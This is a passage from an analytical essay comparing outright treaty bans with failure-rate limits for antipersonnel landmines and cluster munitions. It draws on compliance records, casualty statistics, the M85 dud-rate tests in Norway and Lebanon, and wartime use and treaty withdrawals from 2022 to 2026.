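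Reporting under the ban was also poor. As of October 2021, 91 of its 164 members had not reported on 2020, and most of those had missed at least two years. This is a worse rate than the protocol's in 2007 or 2011. Missed reports do less damage to the ban than to the protocol, because a country that has destroyed its last mine has little new to report about its stocks, while one that keeps buying self-destructing mines has new batches to test every year.

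Some parties exploited the permission to keep mines for training. The treaty allows only the number "absolutely necessary" but doesn't specify a figure, and in 2021 nineteen parties were each keeping more than 2,000. Sri Lanka had 16,718, Finland 15,851 and Bangladesh 12,050. Bangladesh had last reported using any for training in 2013, and seven countries, including Nigeria and Oman, had never reported using any. It is hard to see why a country needs mines it hasn't reported using in eight years, but without a fixed limit no one can say exactly how many would break the rule.

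Parties also stretched the ten-year deadline for clearance. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2022), 32 parties had clearance deadlines still ahead of them, and only Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe were on course to meet theirs. In 2021 eight parties reported no clearance, and another 11 cleared less than one square kilometre each. Cambodia's first deadline was in 2010. The other parties have extended it three times, first to 2019 and most recently to the end of 2030 (Asia News Network, *Cambodian mine clearance target extended to 2030 amid ongoing border challenges*). These extensions are reasonable, because Cambodia has a huge number of mines and has worked for decades to clear them, but they let a country remain in compliance for as long as the other parties agree to wait. Eritrea was in breach because it missed its deadline without requesting an extension.

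Parties complied much better with the ban on use, production and transfer, which contains no number. Landmine Monitor found no evidence that any party had violated the ban between mid-2020 and October 2021.

### How much did the ban change?

Countries that joined the ban may simply have been those that needed mines least. That fits the 67 parties that never had a stock, which gave up only the option of acquiring one. Others gave up more. About 40 countries have stopped producing antipersonnel mines, and all but three of them joined the ban. Members that had stocks also destroyed an average of more than half a million mines each. Some of those mines were surely obsolete, and armies might have scrapped them anyway, but probably not all within four years.

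Countries outside the ban also changed, and campaigners credit its moral influence. In 1999 researchers estimated that these countries had about 160 million antipersonnel mines, more than three times the 2021 estimate. Most of this apparent fall is a correction to the figure for China. For years the researchers put China's stock at about 110 million, and they lowered this to "less than" 5 million after a Chinese official gave that figure in 2014. Real reductions account for some of the rest. Russia destroyed millions of mines. The United States had about 3 million antipersonnel mines in 2021, whereas in 2002 it had roughly 8.8 million of the self-destructing type alone. Neither country had committed to these cuts in a treaty.

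Trade is better evidence of a general change. Landmine Monitor has not conclusively documented any transfer of antipersonnel mines between states since its first report in 1999, and at least nine countries outside the ban have formally suspended exports. Landmine Monitor attributes this to the campaign for a ban and the stigma that the treaty created. The treaty cannot have started the change, because trade had already dried up by the mid-1990s. The protocol may also have contributed, since the United Nations (2025) lists a 1996 Chinese export moratorium that covers only mines that do not conform to it.

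Governments outside the ban also used mines less. In 2007 only Myanmar and Russia were laying them, and between mid-2020 and October 2021 researchers could confirm new use by only one government, Myanmar's. But most governments are not at war in any given year, and an army with peaceful borders has little reason to lay more mines. A good test of the ban's effect would compare similar armies in similar wars, some bound by the ban and some not, and there have been too few such cases for a firm conclusion.

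States that had not joined the ban could also abandon their restraint more easily than parties could. In January 2020 the United States announced a new policy that dropped its rule against using antipersonnel mines outside Korea. A party to the ban would have had to withdraw from the treaty first.

Votes at the United Nations are even weaker evidence. In 2005, a record 24 countries that had not joined the ban voted for the annual resolution supporting it. Finland, Kuwait and Sri Lanka were among them and later joined the ban, but China also voted for the resolution and kept its mines.

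### The casualty figures

The number of people killed or injured seems to be the best measure of success. Landmine researchers have recorded it since 1999, and their main figures up to 2021 are below.

| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,100 (25 a day) |
| 2013 | 3,456 |
| 2016 | 9,440 |
| 2017 | 7,239 |
| 2019 | 5,853 |
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |

Casualties fell until 2013, then nearly tripled in three years, while the ban's membership hardly changed. Landmine Monitor (2021) attributes the rise mainly to intense wars in which fighters used improvised mines. If wars explain the rise, the end of other wars, rather than the ban, may well explain part of the earlier fall. Over two decades, casualties declined in most of the ban's members, except those at war. Clearance must have helped, but deminers could get in because the fighting had stopped.

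A single war can also distort any comparison between the ban's members and other countries. In 2020 members had 3,642 casualties and non-members had 3,391, of which 2,729 were in Syria. Without Syria, members would have had more than five times as many casualties as non-members, but that comparison would be no more meaningful than the first.

The totals also include many casualties that neither treaty could have prevented by controlling armies' antipersonnel mines. Of the 7,073 people killed or injured in 2020, researchers attributed 4,352 to mines. Improvised mines accounted for 2,119 of these and mines of unknown type for 1,632, nearly all in countries where improvised mines were also hurting people. That leaves only about 600 for factory-made antipersonnel and antivehicle mines combined. Cluster munition remnants and other unexploded weapons caused about another 2,000 casualties.

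Rebel groups show no clear trend towards giving up mines. Researchers found them using antipersonnel mines in nine countries in 2007, four in 2010, ten in 2014–15 and six in 2020–21. At least 70 groups have promised to stop since 1997, but many have since split or disbanded. The protocol's limits are even less likely to influence rebels than the ban is, because rebels who build pressure plates from local materials will not test a thousand of them for reliability.

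The casualty figures are incomplete. Landmine Monitor (2017) reported 8,605 casualties for 2016, and Landmine Monitor (2018) raised this to 9,437 as more records came in, an increase larger than many countries' annual totals. Syria's numbers are probably far too low, and Afghanistan's count covers only civilians.

### What a single mine can prove

Campaigners and journalists did most of the monitoring of the ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the Monitor project as the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime", but says it is not a formal inspection system. Its researchers collect public information, interview officials and make some field visits. This is often enough to monitor a ban, because a photograph can identify a mine and a villager may have seen who laid it. The researchers belong to the campaign and want the ban to succeed, but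 they also publish when countries in the treaty miss deadlines or fail to submit reports.

Finding a mine does not establish who laid it or when, even under a ban. After the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Armenia gave Azerbaijan maps of about 97,000 mines in one district in exchange for 15 detainees. Researchers could not tell whether the maps showed new minefields, old ones or both. Neither country had joined the ban. If Armenia had, the maps alone would not have shown whether it had complied.

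Under a limit on failure rates, investigators have both this problem and a statistical one. Suppose a team finds five live mines in a scattered minefield more than 120 days old, when the protocol allows one in a thousand to still work. If the army laid 500 mines that just met the limit, the team should expect half a live mine on average. The chance of finding five or more would be about one in 5,800, so the find would be very strong evidence of a breach. If the army laid 5,000, the expected number is five, and finding that many is unremarkable. The army knows how many mines it laid but may not have to disclose the number.

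Russia told the UN General Assembly in November 2020 that it doubted the ban's reliability because the treaty lacked tools to make violators comply. Greece and Ukraine had given it some reason for this doubt. The protocol Russia preferred had no inspections, and its central limits were much harder for outsiders to check than the ban's.

Some of the protocol's other rules are as easy to check as a ban. A foreign government that obtained one new Indian M14 mine could use a metal detector to check whether its signal was as strong as that of 8 grammes of iron. If it obtained one of Pakistan's new self-destructing mines, it could wait 30 days to see whether that mine exploded, but it would learn almost nothing about how many of the next thousand would do the same.

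## The same choice over cluster munitions, 2000–2026

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller bombs, called submunitions or bomblets, which should explode when they hit the ground. Those that fail to explode can kill people later, so governments could set a maximum failure rate or ban the weapon, as they could with mines. They had better evidence before making this choice than they'd had for mines, because in 2006 Israel fired a submunition with an excellent reputation for reliability into southern Lebanon, and deminers could count how many had failed.

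### What one per cent leaves behind

The American M270 launcher fires 12 M26 rockets, each with 644 submunitions, so a full load scatters 7,728. If 1 per cent fail, about 77 duds remain. Human Rights Watch gives a failure rate in tests of 5 to 23 per cent for the M77, the submunition in these rockets. At those rates, one load leaves about 390 to 1,780 duds.

Defenders of cluster munitions reply that all weapons sometimes fail. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines and campaigns against cluster munitions, answers with an example in *Notice of Re-Release* (2025). Suppose 10 per cent of warheads and submunitions fail. An army that fires 500 missiles with a single warhead each leaves 50 duds, but 500 missiles with 950 submunitions each leave 47,500. The comparison is a little unfair, because the army would need more than 500 single-warhead missiles to cover the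 same area, but it would have to fire 475,000 to leave as many duds. Submunitions are also small enough for a child to pick up.

A bomblet has to arm itself in the seconds between leaving its container and landing. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes how this works in the M85, an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. An artillery shell carries 49 M85s in stacks and pushes them out of its base about 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A ribbon on each bomblet unfurls, and its drag unscrews the firing pin. The bomblet's spin then moves a small slide outwards, which lines up the detonator with the pin. On impact, the pin drops onto the detonator.

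The M85 also has a self-destruct device, a slow-burning fuse that starts when the slide moves. If the impact does not set off the bomblet, the fuse should do so about five to seven seconds later.

King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that can go wrong before a bomblet arms. The ribbon may tangle or tear off, a neighbouring bomblet may dent the fuze on the way out of the shell, or a bomblet that explodes too early may hit the others with fragments. The self-destruct device can't help in these cases because it works only if the bomblet has armed. It also shares a detonator with the impact fuze, so a faulty detonator disables both. Unlike the battery in a mine, which only has to run down, the self-destruct device has to complete a chain of steps.

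### A number with a movable deadline

In January 2001 the US defense secretary, William Cohen, set a goal for at least 99 per cent of future submunitions to function. The goal applied to weapons that entered full production from 2005, so the armed forces could keep and use their existing stocks.

Norway told a CCW meeting in 2004 that it had adopted its own 1 per cent limit, which applied in any terrain or climate. Richard Moyes of Landmine Action, a British campaign group, suspected that producers and armies had chosen the figure because it was the lowest they could reach in tests. He saw no sign that anyone had based it on the harm to civilians.

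The Pentagon extended the limit to old weapons in June 2008, three weeks after other governments had agreed on a ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), a briefing for American legislators, nobody could waive the new rule. After 2018, American forces would be allowed to use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. Until then, they would need a senior commander's approval to use any others.

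The deadline never took effect. On 30 November 2017 the deputy defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, issued a new policy that lets commanders use the old weapons in extreme situations. It also lets the armed forces keep them until they have enough replacements, but sets no date for that. Shanahan justified the change by citing more capable adversaries and several years in which the Pentagon had spent too little on replacements.

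The 2017 policy kept the 1 per cent limit on failure rates for new purchases, but it also allows the Pentagon to buy submunitions with "advanced features to minimize the risks" and sets no maximum failure rate for them.

Congress set a separate limit for exports in 2009 and has renewed it since. The law bars transfers unless the submunitions, "after arming", leave no more than 1 per cent unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". The limit is demanding because it applies in mud and forest as well as on a test range, but lenient in that it doesn't count submunitions that never armed.

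### The M85 on a gravel field

Governments that wanted to exempt reliable submunitions from a ban usually cited the M85, which many people considered the best available. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed that 0.74 per cent would fail. A British trial in 2005 found a failure rate of 2.3 per cent, and the Ministry of Defence combined the two results into a figure of 1.9 per cent. Norway, which also owned M85s, had measured 2.04 per cent, and its defence minister ordered a larger trial.

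In 2006 Norwegian gunners fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85 bomblets at a flat gravel field in the mountains, where sensors recorded every explosion. Of the bomblets, 104 (1.11 per cent) failed to explode. Even this trial could not show whether the M85 met the 1 per cent limit. A true failure rate of 1 per cent would have produced 94 duds on average, and the ten extra duds could easily be due to chance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 1 per cent, testers would have to find no more than 83 duds in 10,000 bomblets.

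The failure rate also depended on the propellant charge. With the lower charge, 0.92 per cent of the bomblets failed, compared with 1.47 per cent with the higher one, which spins the shell faster and puts more strain on the fuzes. A government could therefore report compliance or a breach with the same ammunition, depending on the charge it used. The longer guns of Israel, Britain, Germany and Switzerland can fire a still stronger charge, which the Norwegian guns could not.

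The trial hardly tested the self-destruct device. Nearly all the bomblets that armed exploded when they hit the hard gravel, leaving only 35 for the device to destroy. It worked in 26, or 74 per cent. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11 per cent. On soft ground the impact fuze would fail more often, so the device would matter much more. If 20 per cent of the bomblets were left for the device to destroy, and it was no more reliable than in the trial, about 5 per cent of all the bomblets would remain as armed duds, in addition to those that never armed.

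### Eight shells in Lebanon

During the 34-day war of 2006, Israel fired an estimated four million submunitions into southern Lebanon. The local mine action centre thought that about a quarter of them, or one million, had failed to explode. Most were old American types without self-destruct devices, but some were M85s. Israel did not release data on how many it had fired or where they had landed.

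King and colleagues calculated the failure rate from the remains on the ground. Every M85 shell they found in Lebanon had carried 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing and a separate base unit. If a clearance team found three base units and 17 duds, 17 of 147 bomblets had failed. The researchers confirmed 19 sites where M85s had landed and examined six in detail. The evidence at three was complete enough to calculate a failure rate.

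| Place | M85s fired | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, lower charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norway, higher charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, site 804 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

These figures leave out shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened, because the researchers wanted to measure the bomblet, not the shell. At one site, three such shells, carrying 147 bomblets in total, left another 43 duds, all of which a farmer there would have had to deal with.

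The sample is small, at most eight shells, and not random. Deminers knew about a site only if somebody had reported duds there, so a place where every M85 had exploded could not have entered the sample. This selection could have raised the measured rate, perhaps from a true rate of 6 per cent to 10, but it cannot reconcile the results with the claimed 1 per cent. If each bomblet fails independently with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that a shell leaves six or more duds is about one in 100,000. Israel would have had to fire about five million M85s to expect one such shell, which is more than the total number of submunitions of all types that it fired in the war.

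The Mines Advisory Group, a British demining charity, estimated a much lower failure rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent at another site after a limited job there, but it recommended a full search because it expected to find more duds. Switzerland objected that it had modified its own M85s. King and colleagues replied that small design changes would not prevent most of the failures they had seen.

The researchers' employers and sponsor also had an interest in the result. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the work while Norway was leading the talks on a ban, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid. But Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and the Norwegian army had bought the M85 believing that it worked.

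It is not clear why the M85 did so much worse in Lebanon. Soft ground is a poor explanation, because the soil at these sites was mostly hard and about half of the duds had never armed, which bomblets do in the air. These unarmed duds made up roughly 5 per cent of all the bomblets, compared with 1 per cent in Norway. Faster spin from a stronger charge could account for some of the difference, but nobody outside the Israeli army knew which charge the gunners had used. The bomblets dated from 1990, six or seven years before Norway's, but the researchers doubted that their age mattered much.

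The M85 still did better than the old American types. Its self-destruct device may not have been the reason, since the M85 was also newer and better made.

### When is a dud dangerous?

Some governments and manufacturers wanted to count only armed duds. In 2007 Germany proposed a CCW protocol against submunitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1 per cent or more. Only nine of the 104 duds in Norway's trial had armed, so by this measure the M85's failure rate there was about 0.1 per cent. The M85 would also have satisfied the "after arming" wording of the American export law, at least on gravel. Its manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, cited a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent. By the same measure, its failure rate in Lebanon was about 5 per cent.

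Norwegian scientists tested whether unarmed duds were harmless by putting them in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes, to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected none to explode, but 18 of the 93 unarmed M85s did. A measure that excludes unarmed duds therefore omits some that can kill people.

### What the 2008 convention exempts

Norway and other governments that had lost patience with the CCW began separate talks in Oslo in February 2007. Østern recalls in *M85 study revisited* that hardly any state in these talks defended submunitions without self-destruct devices. The main dispute was over whether to exempt submunitions with such devices, or those with a failure rate below 1 per cent.

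King and colleagues argued that such an exemption would need common test rules, openness about results and unusually thorough inspections, which few states or producers would accept. They also thought it might legitimise the weapons and lead armies to use more of them. The negotiators rejected the exemption when they agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. In December, 94 states signed the convention, which took effect in August 2010. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan did not attend the talks.

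The convention bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of cluster munitions, but its definition leaves out a weapon that meets all five of these criteria:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

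An inspector can check most of these criteria by taking one weapon apart, counting the submunitions and weighing them. The M85 fails every criterion. A shell holds 49 submunitions, each weighs about 300 grams, none can detect a target, the self-destruct device is a burning fuse, and there is no battery to run down. No test result could change that, so Israel's missing records and Norway's choice of propellant would not matter.

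The two kinds of rule treat the CBU-105, an American bomb, differently. Its submunitions use sensors to find vehicles, and it meets the American 1 per cent limit, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the convention bans it because it carries 40 submunitions. The United States is not a party to the convention, yet the bomb's manufacturer, Textron, later stopped making it because orders were falling. Landmine Monitor quotes the company's complaint that "the current political environment" had made it hard to get sales approved.

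A designer can meet one of the criteria without making the weapon legal. Israel's M999 artillery shell reportedly carries nine submunitions, just under the limit, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal (2025), an online archive of photographed weapons. But the shell is an antipersonnel weapon, and its submunitions do not seek out individual targets.

The limit of nine submunitions also caps the number of duds, which a failure rate does not. If all 12 rockets in an M270 launcher met the convention's criteria, they could carry at most 108 submunitions. Even if every submunition failed, the rockets would leave 108 duds, only 31 more than a full load of M26 rockets with a 1 per cent failure rate. The convention does not limit how many rockets an army may fire, but each rocket can do much less damage after an attack.

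The criteria do not guarantee that the permitted weapons work. A manufacturer has to fit a sensor and an electronic self-destruct mechanism, but the convention sets no minimum reliability for either. Requiring proof of reliability would have been difficult because these submunitions are expensive, and King and colleagues thought that firing enough of them for a meaningful test would cost too much. The "detect and engage" criterion also describes what the submunition does, so an inspector may need the software or a demonstration to confirm that a weapon meets it.

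The convention therefore bans bomblets that explode wherever they fall but permits a kind that searches for its own target. According to GICHD's *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), the permitted kind scans the ground with radar or infrared sensors after release. The fuze stays armed if the sensors detect a target with enough confidence; otherwise, the submunition destroys itself at a set height. GICHD also warns that such weapons have limited ability to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

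Sensor-fuzed submunitions are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, because the soldier who fires them does not choose which vehicle they hit. The negotiators were trying to prevent wide-area attacks and duds. Using a few heavy submunitions that search for vehicles reduces both, but does not remove the risk that a sensor will target a bus. In 1997, governments had rejected a similar exemption that Australia proposed for mines, but delegates then doubted that such a mine existed, whereas sensor-fuzed submunitions already existed in 2008.

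### The protocol that failed in 2011

The CCW parties kept negotiating because most large military powers had stayed outside the new convention. Their 2011 draft protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. After a transition of up to 12 years, newer ones would have needed either a safeguard such as a self-destruct device or a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, a standard the M85 would have met.

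The United States supported the draft, arguing that it would at least restrict the countries with most of the world's stocks. About 50 states, the ICRC and the campaigners opposed it, objecting that governments would be approving weapons that most of them had just banned. A country could then have ignored the convention and claimed that its new cluster munitions complied with international law. The parties failed to reach consensus in November 2011, and the draft lapsed. The consensus rule that had prevented a ban on mines in 1996 had now allowed supporters of a ban to block weaker restrictions.

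One disadvantage of the opponents' choice is that no treaty specifically about cluster munitions restricts their use by the United States, Russia or Ukraine. The ban on weapons made before 1980 would have been easy to check, as long as the weapons carried a production date. The rules for newer weapons would probably have achieved much less, judging by the mine protocol, whose parties rarely asked each other for evidence. A state could also have complied by adding a self-destruct device without showing that the device worked.

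### Dud rates from Ukraine to the new American shell

In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send cluster shells to Ukraine. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, said it would send only shells with a dud rate of no more than 2.35 per cent. He cited five tests between 1998 and 2020, which the Pentagon did not publish. Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 14 per cent for older American cluster munitions, and 40 per cent for Russian ones. A shell with 72 bomblets leaves an average of fewer than two duds at 2.35 per cent, and about ten at 14 per cent.

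Even the Pentagon's figure was more than twice the limit in the export law. President Biden got around the law with a provision that allows aid "vital" to American security. According to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026), his administration made at least seven transfers of undisclosed size by October 2024. Ukraine was short of ordinary shells, and Russia had been firing cluster munitions at it since the start of the invasion. These were serious reasons, but a limit does little to restrain a government that can waive it when it most wants the weapon.

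A larger transfer may follow. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress it was ready to let Türkiye sell Ukraine nearly 50,000 old cluster munitions containing more than 10 million submunitions. Most are artillery shells of a type the United States retired in 1994. If 2 to 14 per cent of the submunitions fail to explode, firing them all would leave about 200,000 to 1.4 million duds. Congress let its 15-day period for objections pass, and talks on the sale were continuing, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*.

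Lithuania left the convention on 6 March 2025, six months after giving notice. It was the first state to leave, and others soon withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty. Lithuania argued in its notice that better technology had reduced the risk of duds, and said it would adopt "advanced munitions" with self-destruct features. Negotiators had rejected much the same argument in 2008. Norwegian People's Aid responded by republishing the M85 research, and said that no new cluster munition on the market or in development changed the research's main conclusions. That is a campaigner's judgement, but Lithuania's notice, as Østern quotes it, gives no failure rate that would contradict it.

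The US Army is also buying a new cluster shell, the XM1208, to replace its old ones. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, worth at least $210 million according to Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026). When The Intercept (2026) asked for the XM1208's failure rate, an army spokesman replied that the shell had passed all the required tests and complied with Pentagon policy. Compliance does not imply a failure rate below 1 per cent, because the shell could comply with the 2017 policy through its "advanced features" instead.

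Israel's last manufacturer of cluster munitions, Israel Military Industries, became part of Elbit Systems in 2018, and Elbit announced that it would stop making them, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. But the Israeli government never promised to give them up, and a state-owned company, Tomer, is now making the American shells.

### Members and outsiders in 2026

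The convention had 112 parties in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) found no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any of them since 2008. Researchers could not establish who used cluster munitions in Mali, a party, in May 2026. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German summary of the campaign's annual survey, reports that 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. No party has any declared stocks left to destroy. This is a better record than the Mine Ban Treaty's, under which Greece and Ukraine missed their destruction deadlines by years.

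Only about half of the parties file their annual reports regularly, which is no better than under the mine treaties. Parties could also become involved in other countries' trade. For example, the proposed Turkish sale would go partly through private companies in Bulgaria, which is a party.

The convention has had much less influence on states that have not joined it. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and researchers found signs of new production in nine countries. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) also reports allegations against Israel and the United States that the researchers could not verify. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, and Russia was the only other country to vote against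 it.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than in 2024, according to MAG (2026). At least 927 of them were in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and duds caused 117, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). A limit on failure rates could have prevented at most the 117 casualties from duds, because submunitions that explode as intended still kill and injure people. However, figures from one year of heavy fighting understate the danger from duds, which can explode decades later. Laos, where American aircraft dropped cluster bombs in the 1960s and 1970s, recorded new casualties in 2025.

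## Both kinds of rule in wartime, 2022–2026

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia was bound only by the 1996 protocol, while Ukraine was bound by both the protocol and the Mine Ban Treaty. Both armies have since used antipersonnel mines, and five other countries near Russia have left the treaty.

### Russia's mines and the protocol

Russian forces have used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Factory markings show that some were made in the Soviet era and others as recently as 2021. In February 2026 Ukraine's national mine action platform estimated that about 132,000 square kilometres, almost a quarter of the country, may contain mines or unexploded ordnance, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). That figure includes ordnance from both armies.

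The campaign judges the 13 types by the ban, which Russia never joined, rather than by Amended Protocol II, which Russia did join. In a November 2024 working paper for the CCW parties, Ukraine and 45 other delegations expressed grave concern about reports that Russia was breaking its obligations under the protocol. They singled out PFM-1 mines that drones had dropped in populated areas, objecting to where the mines fell rather than to how often they failed.

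The campaign's descriptions of the mines are enough for a rough comparison with the protocol.

| Mines used by Russia | What the protocol requires |
|---|---|
| PMN-2 and PMN-4 (pressure mines, no self-destruct mechanism listed) | A fenced and guarded field if soldiers lay them by hand; no scattering from the air |
| OZM-72 with a tripwire | A fenced and guarded field |
| MON series and MOB with a tripwire (fragments thrown in one direction) | A fenced and guarded field, or up to 72 hours right beside the unit that placed them |
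| PFM-1S, POM-2 and POM-3 (scattered, with self-destruction) | The 1996 limits on failure rates |

Outsiders can check the first row much more easily than the last, which requires Russian records. Russian soldiers have posted footage of drones laying PMN-4s, and a mine dropped from an aircraft counts as remotely delivered. If those PMN-4s had no self-destruct mechanism, laying each one broke the protocol, and an investigator could show this with only the footage and one recovered mine. For the PFM mines, it matters which version the drones dropped, because the older PFM-1 lacks the PFM-1S's self-destruct timer.

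The most serious allegation is that mines were directed at civilians, which the protocol forbids no matter how soon timers would destroy the mines. Human Rights Watch verified footage from Russian military-affiliated channels of drones dropping PFM-1s in residential parts of Kherson, where the mines injured several people. One resident said that some arrived in plastic bags, possibly as a disguise.

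The POM-3 also revives an argument from 1997, when delegates at Oslo rejected Australia's proposal to exempt mines that harm only combatants. In 2015 the POM-3's designers claimed that its sensor could tell combatants from civilians by their footsteps. That is hard to believe, since a farmer in heavy boots probably shakes the ground much as a soldier does. Even a mine that correctly detected a soldier could harm a civilian walking beside him.

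### Ukraine's mines and the ban

The best-documented Ukrainian breach of the ban was around Izium in 2022, while Russia occupied the city. Human Rights Watch found that Uragan rockets had scattered PFM mines near Russian positions there, and that the mines killed or injured at least 11 civilians. A United Nations commission of inquiry also judged that Ukrainian forces had probably used such mines.

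Photographs taken by a deminer in 2023 strengthened the case. They showed warhead sections from a type of rocket that carries only PFM-1S mines, 312 per rocket. One section bore a handwritten word in Ukrainian and the name of an organisation based in Kyiv. The breach could be recognised without counting duds, but only the handwriting and the position of the front line suggested who had fired the rockets.

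Ukraine promised to look into the reports, and its security service opened an investigation. In June 2024, Ukraine told the other parties that it "continues to fully comply" with its obligations. By late 2025, it had not announced a result from the investigation.

Evidence of later use comes mostly from soldiers' posts, which show drones dropping several kinds of antipersonnel mine, including a 3D-printed one that Ukrainians call the "Wing". In December 2024, a group raising money for parts to make 10,000 mines announced that the mines would have no self-destruct mechanism. Ukraine stated in its official report of April 2025 that it does not produce antipersonnel mines. Fundraisers may exaggerate, and researchers could not verify where the mines in the videos fell. But if drones dropped mines without a self-destruct mechanism, Ukraine broke the performance standard as well as the ban.

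### A treaty suspended by one side

On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the operation of the Mine Ban Treaty until the war ended. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and under its withdrawal clause Ukraine could not have left while it was at war.

Ukraine's draft law was based instead on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave or suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. The draft's stated reason was that Ukraine had joined the ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States pledged not to use force against Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign ministry also says that Russia's mass use of mines gives the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage".

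The campaign replies that the ban applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and was written to apply in war regardless of who starts it. It also contends that Article 62 does not apply during armed conflict, because of Article 73 of the same convention. That overstates Article 73, which provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The withdrawal clause gives the critics a better argument, because Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and the negotiators at Oslo had discussed the case of a state that wants to leave during a war.

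Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that several governments have lodged objections with the United Nations. Switzerland decided to object in October 2025, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. ReliefWeb's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* describes Ukraine's use of mines and its attempted suspension as grave breaches. Neither the objections nor the criticism has visibly changed Ukraine's conduct. Many of the objecting governments also want Ukraine to win the war, which probably limits how hard they will press.

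### Five withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty through its withdrawal procedure. Because they were at peace, each withdrawal took effect six months after the country gave notice.

| State | Gave notice | Left | Earlier view of its armed forces | Stated plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No current need to leave (December 2024) | Acquire mines |
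| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Against leaving (January 2024) | Acquire mines |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | – | Produce mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Mines not a critical capability (2022) | Produce mines |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | – | Produce mines |

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. They wrote that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later, Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but had to prepare for changes in its surroundings.

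These reasons fit awkwardly with what some of their own officers had recently said. Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, told Latvian television in January 2024 that landmines were not effective against mechanised infantry and that other weapons were far more efficient. In December 2024 his Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee that Estonia could achieve its military objectives without leaving the treaty. Ministers may reasonably weigh things a commander does not, such as deterrence or solidarity with neighbours. But Finland did not publish the review it completed in March 2025, so outsiders cannot tell what new evidence, if any, changed the government's mind.

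The five states that left the ban are all still bound by Amended Protocol II, which leaves them a choice between guarded minefields and mines with timers. Kalniņš had already pointed out that watching minefields around the clock would take a lot of soldiers in peacetime. A government that wants a long mined border with few guards will therefore need mines with timers, and it will have to test them.

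By late November 2026 Poland and Finland were planning to make millions of antipersonnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). But none of the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty was among the governments that Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found to have newly used these mines. Those were the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

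### Thailand's complaint against Cambodia

Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the landmine ban, also fought each other in July 2025. On 16 July three Thai soldiers on a border patrol set off a mine, and Thailand accused Cambodia of recently laying PMN-2 mines there. A Thai soldier lost his leg to another mine on 23 July, and four days of fighting followed.

Thailand sent Cambodia a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General on 24 July, using the treaty's procedure for resolving doubts about compliance. It received Cambodia's reply in October. Cambodia said that the mines were old and lay on its own side of the border, and that nobody had independently investigated the claims.

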